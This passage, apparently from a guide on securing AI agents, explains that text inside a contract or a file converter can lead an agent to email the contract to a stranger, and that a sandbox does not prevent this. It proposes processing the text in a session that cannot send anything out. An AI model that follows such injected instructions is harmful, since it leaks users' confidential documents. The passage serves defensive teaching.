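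The last column changes much less than the others. In every setting, the agent reads text that the converter's author controls, and the client who wrote the contract controls some of it too. As with the invoice reader in its container, a sandbox doesn't stop that text from leading the agent to email the contract to a stranger. Ana can prevent that by having the agent process the text in a session that can't send anything out. If she only wants to read the contract herself, she can open the converted file without showing it to the agent.
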